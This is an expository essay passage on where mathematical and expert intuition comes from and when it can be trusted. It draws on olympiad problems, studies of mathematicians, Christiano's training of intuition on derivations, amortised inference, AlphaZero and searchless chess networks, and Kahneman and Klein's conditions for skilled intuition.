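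2. Before the last number goes down, the other nine form an unbroken run. The last number is therefore 1 or 10.
3. If it is 10, the nine numbers before it are a valid order of 1 to 9. If it is 1, they are a valid order of 2 to 10, and there are just as many of those, because subtracting 1 from every number turns one kind into the other. Any such order of nine numbers also becomes a valid order of ten when you add the missing number at the end.
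4. So ten numbers have twice as many orders as nine, and the same argument works for every other length. Starting from one order and doubling nine times gives 2⁹ = 512.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. *On Reading Solutions* (Chen, 2017) calls such a step the ocean-crossing point, where a problem goes from essentially unsolved to essentially solved. Chen took the image from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared a bogus proof to a short drive from Boston that supposedly reaches Beijing without crossing an ocean. A contestant who has seen a few similar problems might notice the unbroken run at once. One who hasn't can still find it in the small cases by looking at what the eight orders have in common instead of counting them.

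Writing out the proof also tests the idea. Chen says he sometimes discovers at this stage that the solution in his head doesn't work. He can sometimes fix it with a small patch, but other times the whole solution fails. Contestants who only have to submit a numerical answer, such as 512, can skip this test.

### Strong solvers who report no intuition

Some strong contestants don't think of themselves as using intuition. Brian Hamrick has reported solving olympiad geometry with no sense of intuition. Chen similarly says that he has a high success rate at olympiad geometry but doesn't think he has much ingenuity. He calls his solutions "very algorithmic", meaning that other well-trained students ought to find them too.

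Such people may recognise things without noticing that they do. Simon's definition of intuition requires no particular feeling, and someone who "just" takes the next standard step still has to pick it from the many available. Or they may be working through a short list of methods and discarding the ones that fail. Olympiad geometry is narrow enough to make this plausible. Chen thinks a few basic tools are enough for most of the easy and medium-difficulty problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can't tell by introspection which explanation is right, and it may differ from person to person.

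DeFranco and Hilton (2000), in *Característiques distintives entre processos mecànics i processos humans de resolució de problemes*, take almost the opposite view of good problem solving. A machine classifies a problem and applies the method for that class, while a skilled person looks for whatever is special about the problem and uses the general method only as a last resort. For example, a computer asked for 39 × 41 does the multiplication, while a person can notice that the numbers are one either side of 40, so the answer is 40² − 1, or 1599.

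Thomas DeFranco had earlier compared two groups of eight men, all mathematicians, on problems with no standard method. His results appear in *A Perspective on Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise* (DeFranco, 1996), and *What Does It Take To Be An Expert Problem Solver?* (Selden and Selden, 1997) summarises them. The men in the first group had national or international reputations and had published 836 articles between them. Those in the second were professional mathematicians with doctorates but without such reputations, and had published 132. Each man worked on four problems, with as much time as he wanted, while DeFranco observed and recorded him. The first group succeeded in 29 of its 32 attempts and the second in 7.

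One of the four problems was to prove that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two sides, then the angle opposite it is smaller than the average of the other two angles. It helps to simplify the claim first. The three angles add up to 180°, so an angle *A* is below the average of the others exactly when it is below 60°. Call the side opposite it *a* and the other sides *b* and *c*. The law of cosines gives

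cos *A* = (*b*² + *c*² − *a*²) / 2*bc*.

Since *a* is less than (*b* + *c*)/2, cos *A* is greater than (3*b*² + 3*c*² − 2*bc*)/(8*bc*). That fraction is at least ½ because *b*² + *c*² is at least 2*bc*, so *A* is less than 60°.

Some mathematicians in both groups couldn't remember a fact they needed, such as the law of cosines. This held back only the less distinguished group, although there were other routes to a proof, such as the law of sines. DeFranco attributed much of the difference to control, meaning decisions about which approach to pursue, change or drop. The less distinguished group avoided the long, unproductive attempts typical of students, but made poor use of what it knew.

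The gap is huge, but it comes from sixteen people and four problems. DeFranco also chose the groups by reputation, which mathematicians can earn by being good at hard problems. The study does show that years of mathematics and a doctorate don't guarantee skill on unfamiliar problems. In an earlier pilot with eight other mathematicians, many also failed to solve the problems. But DeFranco measured what people could already do, not how the successful ones had learned to do it. DeFranco and Hilton suggest that the others may have learned proofs as mechanically as they had learned algorithms, which would explain the result, but nobody tested this.

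### Guessing before proving

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya wanted students to learn to guess as well as to prove. He distinguished demonstrative reasoning, which is proof, from plausible reasoning, which gathers evidence from examples and analogies. Mathematicians publish the proof, but in Pólya's view they discover it by plausible reasoning. Counting the orders of 1, 2, 3 and 4 numbers and looking through them for a common feature were both plausible reasoning.

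Pólya also wrote down strategies for finding proofs, such as solving an easier related problem or dropping one of the conditions. Alan Schoenfeld, who later taught a course on problem solving, used the second to work out whether a square can always fit inside a triangle with all its corners on the sides. He dropped the condition that the shape must be a square and looked at rectangles standing on the longest side. A low rectangle is wider than it is tall and a high one is taller than it is wide, so one in between must be a square. If the triangle has base *b* and height *h*, a rectangle of height *y* has width *b*(1 − *y*/*h*). Its width and height are equal when *y* = *bh*/(*b* + *h*), which is the side length of the square.

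Schoenfeld was excited when he first came across Pólya's strategies as a young mathematician in 1974, but coaches for the Putnam, a notoriously hard American undergraduate contest, then kept telling him that the strategies were of little or no use. Selden and Selden think Pólya described what mathematicians do without giving enough detail for anyone else to do it. A student advised to "find an easier problem" still doesn't know which one to look for, and a list specific enough to settle that would be too long to learn. Eichenlaub makes a similar complaint about rules without triggers.

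The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who saw intuition as the instrument of invention, thought mathematicians used it mainly to choose which of the many procedures in analysis would lead to their goal. In an essay, he also described an idea that came to him unprompted as he stepped onto a bus. He realized that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain, carried on with his conversation and checked the result when he got home. Elsewhere in the essay, he admitted that the same feeling of certainty sometimes turned out to be wrong when he tried to write the proof.

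Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, built on this in a book about invention in mathematics. He described a period of conscious work, a rest during which the mind keeps working unconsciously, a sudden idea, and then verification. He asked other scientists how they thought, and Albert Einstein replied that he worked with signs and more or less clear images, which he could reproduce and combine at will. People wrote these accounts from memory and mostly about their successes, and they left out the years of examples that came before.

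The American mathematician William Thurston described building up an intuition for certain three-dimensional spaces over several years, from "a repertoire of constructions, examples and proofs" (quoted in D'Alessandro and Stevens). This intuition led him to conjecture that all three-dimensional spaces of a broad kind have a certain geometric structure. A few years later he proved this for one large class of them. Grigori Perelman proved the general case in 2002 and 2003.

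To get evidence more representative than famous anecdotes, Leone Burton interviewed seventy research mathematicians about a problem they were working on for *Why is Intuition so Important to Mathematicians but Missing from Mathematics Education?* (1999). Of these, 83 per cent recognised something important in their work that could be called intuition, insight or instinct, and fewer than five denied that it existed. The 83 per cent may be slightly high because Burton prompted some of them. If someone hadn't mentioned intuition, she asked why not, and if they had described something like it, she asked whether they would call it that.

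Those who recognised intuition mostly attributed it to knowledge and experience, though a few thought you either had it or you didn't. One of the doubters said of a feeling that a certain method would work, "It is not intuition, because it comes from experience." Simon's definition counts such a feeling as intuition precisely because it comes from experience, so some of the disagreement was about what the word means.

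The seventy mathematicians in Burton's study also disagreed about how far to trust intuition. One compared intuitions to prejudice, which can be "a very blinding thing". Women expressed more doubt about their own intuitions than men did, and some saw intuition in colleagues but not in themselves. Another mathematician often woke up with a solution and said that none had yet been incorrect, but then said that they were right more often than not. Nobody in the study counted how often such solutions were right.

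Burton was most surprised that none of the mathematicians interviewed talked about trying to make their intuitions more frequent or more reliable. They thought intuition came from learning, yet few seemed to treat it as something they could teach, and several complained that their students had none. We can learn from interviews like these what mathematicians believe about where intuition comes from, but not whether they are right.

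### What rigour does to early intuition

The mathematician Terence Tao has described three stages of learning mathematics. In the pre-rigorous stage, which lasts until early in an undergraduate degree, students work from examples, loose ideas and informal arguments. In the rigorous stage, they learn to work with exact definitions and proofs. In the post-rigorous stage, from around the end of graduate school, they return to intuition, now supported by theory.

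The idea of a limit illustrates what the middle stage does. D'Alessandro and Stevens note that students often start out thinking that a sequence with a limit gets closer and closer to it but never reaches it. That is a reasonable conclusion from 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The formal definition requires only that, however small a margin you choose, all the terms from some point on stay within that margin of the limit. By this definition, the sequence 1, 0, ½, 0, ⅓, 0, … has the limit 0. From the 201st term on, for example, every term is below 0.01. Yet every second term equals 0, and the sequence moves away from 0 again after each one. The definition removes both "never reaches" and "closer and closer" from the student's intuition, and keeps the useful idea that the terms end up near the limit and stay there.

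Tao thinks the danger of this stage is that students discard all their early intuition, not just the faulty parts, and can then only handle mathematics formally. He wants rigour to destroy bad intuition and improve the good. Someone stuck in the middle stage can prove that (3*n*² + *n*)/(*n*² + 5) tends to 3 if told the limit. A post-rigorous mathematician sees the limit at a glance, because only the *n*² terms matter for large *n*. They can also prove it by showing that the difference from 3 is (*n* − 15)/(*n*² + 5), which is less than 1/*n* once *n* passes 15.

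*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), written by a philosopher, points out that Tao's account describes how a person develops. The account fits what many mathematicians say about their own education, but it comes from one exceptional mathematician's experience and teaching. Tao gives no figures on how many students get stuck or what gets them moving again.

### Brain scans and blackboards

Two groups of researchers have tried to avoid relying on what mathematicians say about themselves. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned fifteen professional mathematicians and fifteen specialists in the humanities and social sciences while they judged whether statements about advanced mathematics or other subjects were true. In his lecture slides, Dehaene (2017) describes the main task as a quick, intuitive judgment.

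Mathematical statements activated the same brain regions in the mathematicians, whether the subject was algebra, analysis, topology or geometry. The other group didn't show this pattern. The regions are on both sides of the brain and didn't overlap with the classical language areas. They included areas that people use for basic tasks involving number and space, which fits Einstein's reply to Hadamard better than the theory that mathematicians think mainly in words.

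A scan like this can't show how the mathematicians got that way. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, who had no part in the study, said in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that nobody yet knows whether becoming an expert changes how people do arithmetic or whether learning arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics. He suggested teaching advanced mathematics to people who don't know any and scanning them as they learn. The word "intuitive" is also ambiguous. A mathematician who quickly judges a statement true might be recognising a pattern, remembering a theorem or deriving the result very quickly, and the location of the brain activity doesn't show which.

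For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025) filmed six mathematicians with doctorates, three men and three women, at blackboards in their own departments. Each attempted two problems from the Putnam competition, where the median score in most years is zero or one out of 120. In about four hours of video, they voiced 24 insights with an "aha" or an "oh, I see".

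The researchers recorded every time a mathematician's attention moved from one thing on the board to another, such as from an equation to a diagram. They then calculated how surprising each move was, given that person's moves over the previous minute. This measure, called surprisal, is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability of the move. One mathematician often looked from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers beside it, a move with a probability of about 0.44 and a surprisal of 1.2. About thirty seconds before one of her insights, she looked from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board, a move with a probability of 0.11 and a surprisal of about 3.2.

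On average, moves started becoming less predictable more than two minutes before an insight. The idea of looking for this change comes from research on ecosystems, which often fluctuate more before they tip into a new state. The rise was small. Average surprisal was 1.07 at ordinary times and 1.23 just before an insight, roughly the difference between a move with a 48 per cent chance and one with a 43 per cent chance. When the researchers shuffled the order of the moves 500 times, only about 3 per cent of the shuffled versions showed a rise as large as the real one.

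So Poincaré's idea on the bus may have developed less suddenly than it seemed to him, although a study of mathematicians working at blackboards is only weak evidence for that. The researchers counted exclamations, and people can say "aha" to a wrong idea as easily as to a right one. They also filmed people who had finished learning to see such connections years before. Tabatabaeian and colleagues leave open several explanations for why the moves become less predictable. Frustration may make mathematicians more willing to let go of a failing idea, or they may decide to look for new combinations, as books on problem solving advise. The board may also help by keeping old ideas in view, so that mathematicians can connect them at a glance.

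## Can intuition be trained on derivations instead of outcomes?

A nurse who suspects an infection learns from the blood test whether she was right. Mathematicians usually learn whether a guess was right by proving or refuting it, so derivations train their intuition as well as check it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018) that people can also train intuition this way in policy and forecasting, where formal proof is unavailable and experiments are expensive or impossible.

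### An economist who learns from models

Christiano imagines an economist who wants to know how a tariff on steel would affect employment. The economist can set up a textbook model of supply and demand and calculate the equilibrium. Suppose steel costs 50 on the world market, domestic mills supply *P* − 20 units at a price of *P*, and buyers want 120 − *P*. The mills then make 30 units, buyers use 70, and imports cover the difference. A tariff of 10 raises the domestic price to 60, so the mills make 40 units and buyers use 60. If it takes two people to make a unit of steel and five to use one, the mills hire 20 people and the firms that use steel lay off 50.

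After working through many such models, the economist can predict roughly how a new one will come out without doing the algebra. In Christiano's account, the process then repeats at a higher level:

1. The economist thinks of ways in which the simple model might be wrong. Laid-off workers might take a long time to find new jobs, for example.
2. They judge the effect of each change quickly, by intuition, and see which ones would alter the conclusion.
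3. After enough of these richer arguments, they can predict how those come out too, and which assumptions matter most.
4. They use this better intuition to build better models and take on harder questions.

Textbook economics could in principle answer all these questions directly, but the full argument behind each answer grows geometrically with every round.

When Christiano works through an argument, he revises his belief about the question. If the result differs from his first guess, he also adjusts the intuition that produced the guess. That intuition affects his views on many other questions, and he thinks adjusting it is 99 per cent of the important work.

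His clearest example is mathematical. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal *f*(*t*) as a sum of pure waves, where *F*(*ω*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) e^(−*iωt*) d*t* gives the contribution of each frequency *ω*. Christiano says he can answer hard questions about it using intuitions that he refined almost entirely by practice. An easy question of this type is what happens to the transform when a recording plays at double speed. Substituting *u* = 2*t* gives

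∫ *f*(2*t*) e^(−*iωt*) d*t* = ½ ∫ *f*(*u*) e^(−*i*(*ω*/2)*u*) d*u* = ½*F*(*ω*/2),

so the frequencies spread over twice the range. Someone who has done many such calculations knows without an integral that a sharp click contains a wider range of frequencies than a long hum. They didn't need to measure any clicks to learn this.

Christiano doesn't think such intuitions have "independent evidential value". If you worked through the underlying arguments in enough detail, the intuition would add nothing to them. The economist therefore can't count a hunch trained on textbook models as a second reason to expect job losses, in addition to the textbook model itself. Christiano also says an economist who could observe thousands of real tariffs should learn from those instead. He admits he has little empirical evidence that his method works well, and thinks gathering that evidence would be a massive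 scientific project.

### Fitting a fast answer to a slow one

Cognitive scientists have studied a mathematical version of this idea. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) use "amortised inference" to mean reusing past inferences to answer related questions. The work of the slow calculations is then spread over many later answers.

Consider a doctor whose patients may have any combination of 20 conditions, which makes about a million possible diagnoses. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a diagnosis *h* given the symptoms *d*:

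*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*d*|*h*′) *P*(*h*′).

The sum runs over all million diagnoses. A doctor who repeated it for every patient would waste a lot of work, because many patients have similar symptoms. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that the brain instead learns a function that goes directly from the question to an approximate answer. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the mathematics. Call the fast answer *Q*_φ(*h*|*d*), where φ stands for adjustable settings that all patients share. Learning means choosing the settings that minimise

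Σ_d *P*_query(*d*) · *D*[*Q*_φ(*h*|*d*) ‖ *P*(*h*|*d*)].

Here *P*_query(*d*) is how often the question *d* comes up. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_h *Q* log(*Q*/*P*), which is zero when the fast and slow answers agree and grows as they differ more. The best settings are therefore those whose answers are closest to the slow ones, on average, over the questions that come up. This is training on derivations, because the learner needs only the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and doesn't have to be told which disease a patient had.

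Averaging is also the method's weakness, because a low average divergence can hide large errors on rare cases. Suppose the predictor is so simple that it must give two kinds of patient the same answer. For 95 per cent of patients, the slow calculation gives a 90 per cent chance of some disease, and for the other 5 per cent it gives a 10 per cent chance. The answer that minimises the average divergence is 88 per cent, which is 2 percentage points too low for the common patients and 78 too high for the rare ones. The divergence is about 0.002 for a common patient and 1.67 for a rare one, but the average is 0.09. More practice on the same mix of patients won't help, because 88 per cent is already the optimum.

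A more flexible predictor could tell the two kinds of patient apart. Dasgupta trained small neural networks on questions from 15 published experiments in which people had judged probabilities. A network with two units in its middle layer gave too little weight to the evidence, much as people do, while one with eight units matched the exact answers almost perfectly. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using one predictor for all cases, and *Everything Is Prediction* treats this loss as a trade-off for answering each new case with almost no computation.

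Dasgupta gave 201 people a guessing game to see whether people also adapt to the questions they meet. A wheel of fortune chose one of two urns, and someone drew a ball from that urn. Participants saw the odds on the wheel, the contents of both urns and the colour of the ball, and judged which urn the ball came from. For one group, the wheel was informative during 80 training questions, giving one urn a 70 to 90 per cent chance, while the two urns held similar mixes of colours. In the other group's training, the urns differed sharply and the wheel was close to even. Both groups then answered the same test questions.

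An exact reasoner would give the wheel and the ball a weight of 1 each. People who had trained on informative wheels gave the wheel a weight of 0.88 and the ball 0.70, while those who had trained on informative urns gave them 0.78 and 0.92. Suppose the wheel gives the right-hand urn a 40 per cent chance, and the ball drawn is red. Eight of the ten balls in the right-hand urn are red, compared with two of the ten in the other. The exact probability that the ball came from the right-hand urn is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73 per cent. The measured weights imply an answer of about 72 per cent from the group trained on informative urns and 65 per cent from the group trained on informative wheels.

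This fits the theory, but the whole experiment took about twelve minutes. The participants may have learned which part of the screen to look at, without compressing any calculation.

One remedy for the gap is to go back to slow reasoning when the fast answer is likely to be poor. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests that slow reasoning should help most when a situation is new, the input is ambiguous or accuracy is especially important. This remedy requires someone to notice that a case is unusual, and the predictor that gives every patient 88 per cent doesn't help with that, because its output is the same for every kind of patient.

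### A program that learns from its own search

The company DeepMind used a loop like Christiano's to build AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe. It started from random play and had no knowledge of chess except the rules. A neural network gives a quick assessment of any position. This consists of a probability *p* for each move and a number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Training goes like this:

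1. In each position, the program searches through many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that lead to good positions and that the search has tried less often.
2. It counts how often the search chose each move, turns the counts into probabilities *π* and picks its move accordingly. It plays both sides.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
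4. The program adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*, then plays more games with the adjusted network.

Step 4 minimises the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages large values of the network's parameters θ. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and after searching the program prefers 20, 70 and 10. The middle term is then 1.14. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the network gives 20, 70 and 10 straight away, without a search. The next search starts from that better guess and can go on to improve it.

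The search serves as the derivation here, though it is not a proof. It stops long before most games end and uses the network's estimate for the position it has reached, much as the economist uses intuition for each subquestion. The loop still makes progress because, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, games played with search are slightly better than the games the network has trained on. Christiano had connected his ideas to AlphaZero's predecessor a few months before his essay on intuition, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).

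AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it was evidently good at judging quickly which positions were worth examining.

Search also gives the network something to learn from at every move. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning for language models, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text) led to a right answer. But AlphaZero learns from outcomes as well as derivations. The rules of chess determine the result *z*, regardless of what the network predicted.

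### Chess without search

AlphaZero still searches when it plays. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had a later version of Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

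The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers and must have learned something more general, as chess masters do with their stored patterns.

The network's rating was only 2299 against other programs on Lichess, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues found a gap of 412 points in their own tournament, which implies an expected score for the network of about one point in twelve against Stockfish. They suggest several reasons why it did so much better against people. Ratings earned against people and against programs may be hard to compare, people tend to resign lost games, and programs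 may punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely.

Search, a form of slow reasoning, added more than 400 points to the scores of two other networks whose intuition was already very good. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's network scored 1992 when it chose moves by its value estimates alone and 2470 with a short search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, went from 2418 to 2858.

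The network also had trouble finishing games that it was winning. A forced checkmate in three moves and one in five both counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so its scores did not favour the faster one. It could switch between winning plans without carrying any of them out, and the longer the game went on, the more chances it had to make a mistake. In the games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five scored above 99 per cent, so those games were not quite free of search.

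*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a later network designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of similar size beat their own network with less computation. One version found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and correctly rated the position as a draw. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 as the teacher and tested a network on positions unlike those it had trained on. The network could combine things it had learned in new arrangements, an ability called compositionality.

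### How errors build up over rounds

Small chances of a mistake add up in arguments too. Suppose each question in Christiano's scheme depends on ten subquestions, and each of those on ten more. After four rounds, the answer depends on 10,000 quick judgments at the lowest level. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and any error spoils the result, the chance of failure after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.99^(10ⁿ). After two rounds, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

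One way to reduce this is to answer each bottom question three times and take the majority answer. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that all three attempts share a fifth of their errors.

| Rounds | Judgments at the bottom | One attempt | Three independent attempts | Three attempts, a fifth of errors shared |
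|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 63% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 26% | 89% |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Making three independent attempts at every level, instead of only at the bottom, would reduce the chance of failure after four rounds to almost nothing, but it would require 30⁴, or 810,000, quick judgments. The attempts also have to be independent, and someone who consults the same intuition three times will mostly get the same answer. Errors would be less likely to coincide if the attempts came from different people, different methods or intuition trained on different cases.

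The assumption that any error spoils the result is too pessimistic for many arguments, which weigh up considerations, so that a small mistake about one shifts the conclusion only slightly. If ten estimates are each off by about 1 and the errors are independent, their average is typically off by only about 0.3. AlphaZero's search benefits from this because it averages the values of many positions. Christiano's essay also proposes that two people settle a disagreement by breaking it into subquestions for a judge, an idea close to debate between AI systems. He concedes that this generally won't work if small disagreements about subquestions can grow into large ones about the conclusion. He expects careful reasoners to mostly avoid this, because people who disagree only slightly each accept that the other's view is plausible.

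Averaging helps with random errors and overconfidence, but an average of ten estimates that are all 1 too high is still 1 too high. There is some evidence, though the effect is small, that people reuse their previous answers, including any errors in them. Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people to judge whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what other officers had done. When people answered a simpler question first, their answer to a larger question that contained it had a correlation of 0.28 with what their earlier answer implied. When the larger question came first, the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero.

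### What outside data has to supply

Making more attempts won't remove an error that all of them share. If the economist trains on models that all assume laid-off workers find new jobs at once, the economist will come to expect this intuitively, and so will colleagues who learned from the same textbook. They can discover the mistake only by checking data from outside the models, such as employment records after real tariffs.

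AlphaZero gets such data from every finished game. Suppose the network overrates a kind of attack, giving it a value of 0.6. A search that stops halfway through the attack will overrate it too, since it relies on the same network. If the attacker then loses, *z* is −1 and the error term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, which pushes the network's estimate down. But the correction works only for positions that come up in its games, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting.

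Christiano's argument holds up best in mathematics. A student can finish a Fourier transform calculation and check every step, so the feedback is exact and the student doesn't need to base guesses on other guesses. In economics, a derivation shows what follows from a model, but the economist still needs data to learn whether the model describes the world. As Christiano says, repeating the process reveals nothing that the textbook assumptions didn't already imply.

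The argument is weakest for forecasts about the future of AI, where Christiano relies on it most. He answers many of the subquestions with his own intuition, so the errors in his answers are likely to be correlated, and he can't look twenty years ahead to correct them. The method may still make his views more consistent and help him notice consequences of his beliefs that he had missed. He also recommends unpacking arguments as far as possible, which replaces some quick judgments with explicit reasoning. Forecasters could go further and work out a random sample of their quick judgments in full to estimate how often those judgments are wrong. If the error rate were 1 per cent, they would need to check about 300 judgments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

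## When is expert intuition reliable, and when does it mislead?

People who forecast twenty years ahead get almost no feedback, while chess players find out within hours how their plans worked. Psychologists have mostly studied experts near one end of this range of feedback or the other, and for decades they drew opposite conclusions about whether expert intuition is reliable, as Klein and Kahneman did before they compared their evidence.

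### The case for experts and the case against

The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of one action, checked it in their imagination, and made good decisions in minutes. According to Kahneman and Klein, they could anticipate how flames would spread through a building, notice signs that a house was about to collapse and judge when to call for more help. Researchers have since found that people decide the same way in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. Some nurses also noticed infections in infants before blood tests detected them.

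The weakness of this research is that it relies mostly on peers to identify experts. If colleagues say that a fire would have spread less under a certain captain, that captain counts as an expert. Peer judgment separates good commanders from mediocre ones, but it doesn't show how close the good ones come to the best possible decision.

The sceptics start from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. A later review of 136 such comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, found the formula more accurate in 63, no difference in 65 and the clinicians more accurate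 in eight.

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching the field tests and interviewing a candidate, he felt strongly that he knew that person and could predict how they would do in training and combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Knowing this didn't weaken the feeling, which Kahneman named the illusion of validity.

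In a study reported in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from the personality test profiles of 861 patients with known diagnoses whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula to imitate each clinician, using the weights the clinician seemed to give the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

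A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments can outperform the clinician because it is consistent. The clinician's judgment can be written as *J* = *M* + *E*, where *M* is the part that the formula reproduces and *E* is everything else, such as the effect of tiredness or the memory of the last patient. If *E* is unrelated to the true diagnosis, it only makes the judgment less accurate. For example, if *M* accounts for 64 per cent of the variance of *J* and correlates with the truth at 0.5, then *J* correlates with the truth at only 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. A clinician who saw something real that the formula missed in unusual cases would do better than 0.4, so Goldberg's result also suggests that his clinicians rarely saw such things.

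Klein's evidence and Meehl's are compatible. Klein compared experts with less able colleagues, while Meehl compared experts with formulas, and a clinician can be better than a novice but worse than a formula.

### Two conditions

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for their disagreements and found few. By 2009 they had agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

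- The environment has high validity, which means that the available cues predict the outcome reliably.
- The person has had an adequate chance to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only when a situation contains signs of what will happen next and the person has learned what those signs mean.

Validity is a property of the task, so talent can't make up for a lack of it. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, but public information about a company is unlikely to show how its shares will do, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Long-range political forecasting may be as hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task,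 and illustrate its difficulty by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Tetlock later found amateurs who were consistently good at forecasting events a few months ahead, which suggests that the difficulty is specific to longer-range forecasts.

High validity doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but their bets improve with experience because the odds are stable. Weak cues take much longer to learn, though. Suppose a cue predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, someone could easily notice within ten cases. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, they could miss the pattern for years because of chance variation. After *n* cases, chance alone makes the observed share of correct predictions vary by about 0.5/√*n*, so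 it takes about 400 cases for a 5-point advantage to be twice that variation. At one case a week, that is nearly eight years, and the person would have to remember every case accurately.

Formulas do best where cues are weak. A statistician with good records can detect a weak cue, and a formula applies it the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein give personal loans as an example. Few borrowers default, so loan officers find it hard to learn who will, and banks have largely replaced the officers' judgment with formulas. Kahneman and Klein don't think Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas show that clinicians overlook strong cues. People usually find strong cues when feedback is good.

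The two conditions also explain which professions do well. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence and found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians, among others, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging whether customers' debts are sound but much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal.

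Fractionated expertise exists in mathematics too. In *Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010) reports that he finds it fairly easy to guess what is true of prime numbers but has much less success with finite groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetries. His guesses about groups were wrong so often that he started guessing the opposite of his first thought. When he published a conjecture about one kind of group, a group theorist disproved it in a few minutes.

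Lipton also tells of a visit to Enrico Bombieri, a leading number theorist. Lipton and a colleague needed a statement about primes to complete a proof. Bombieri told them it was surely true and proving it was hopeless. He may well have been right, but this doesn't count as a success for his intuition, because nobody has found out whether he was.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Poor feedback slows learning, but misleading feedback can make people worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where people learn the right lessons from experience, and wicked ones, where they learn false ones. He and two colleagues later described the difference by how well the cases people learn from match the cases they must judge. By that standard, the medical trainees who practised on too many broken ankles were learning in a mildly wicked environment.

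Hogarth describes a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Suppose he had no skill and chose patients at random, 5 per cent of whom would have fallen ill anyway, and his hands infected half of the others he touched. About 53 per cent of his predictions would come true, while only 5 per cent of the patients he passed over would become ill, so he would look like a brilliant diagnostician from his own records.

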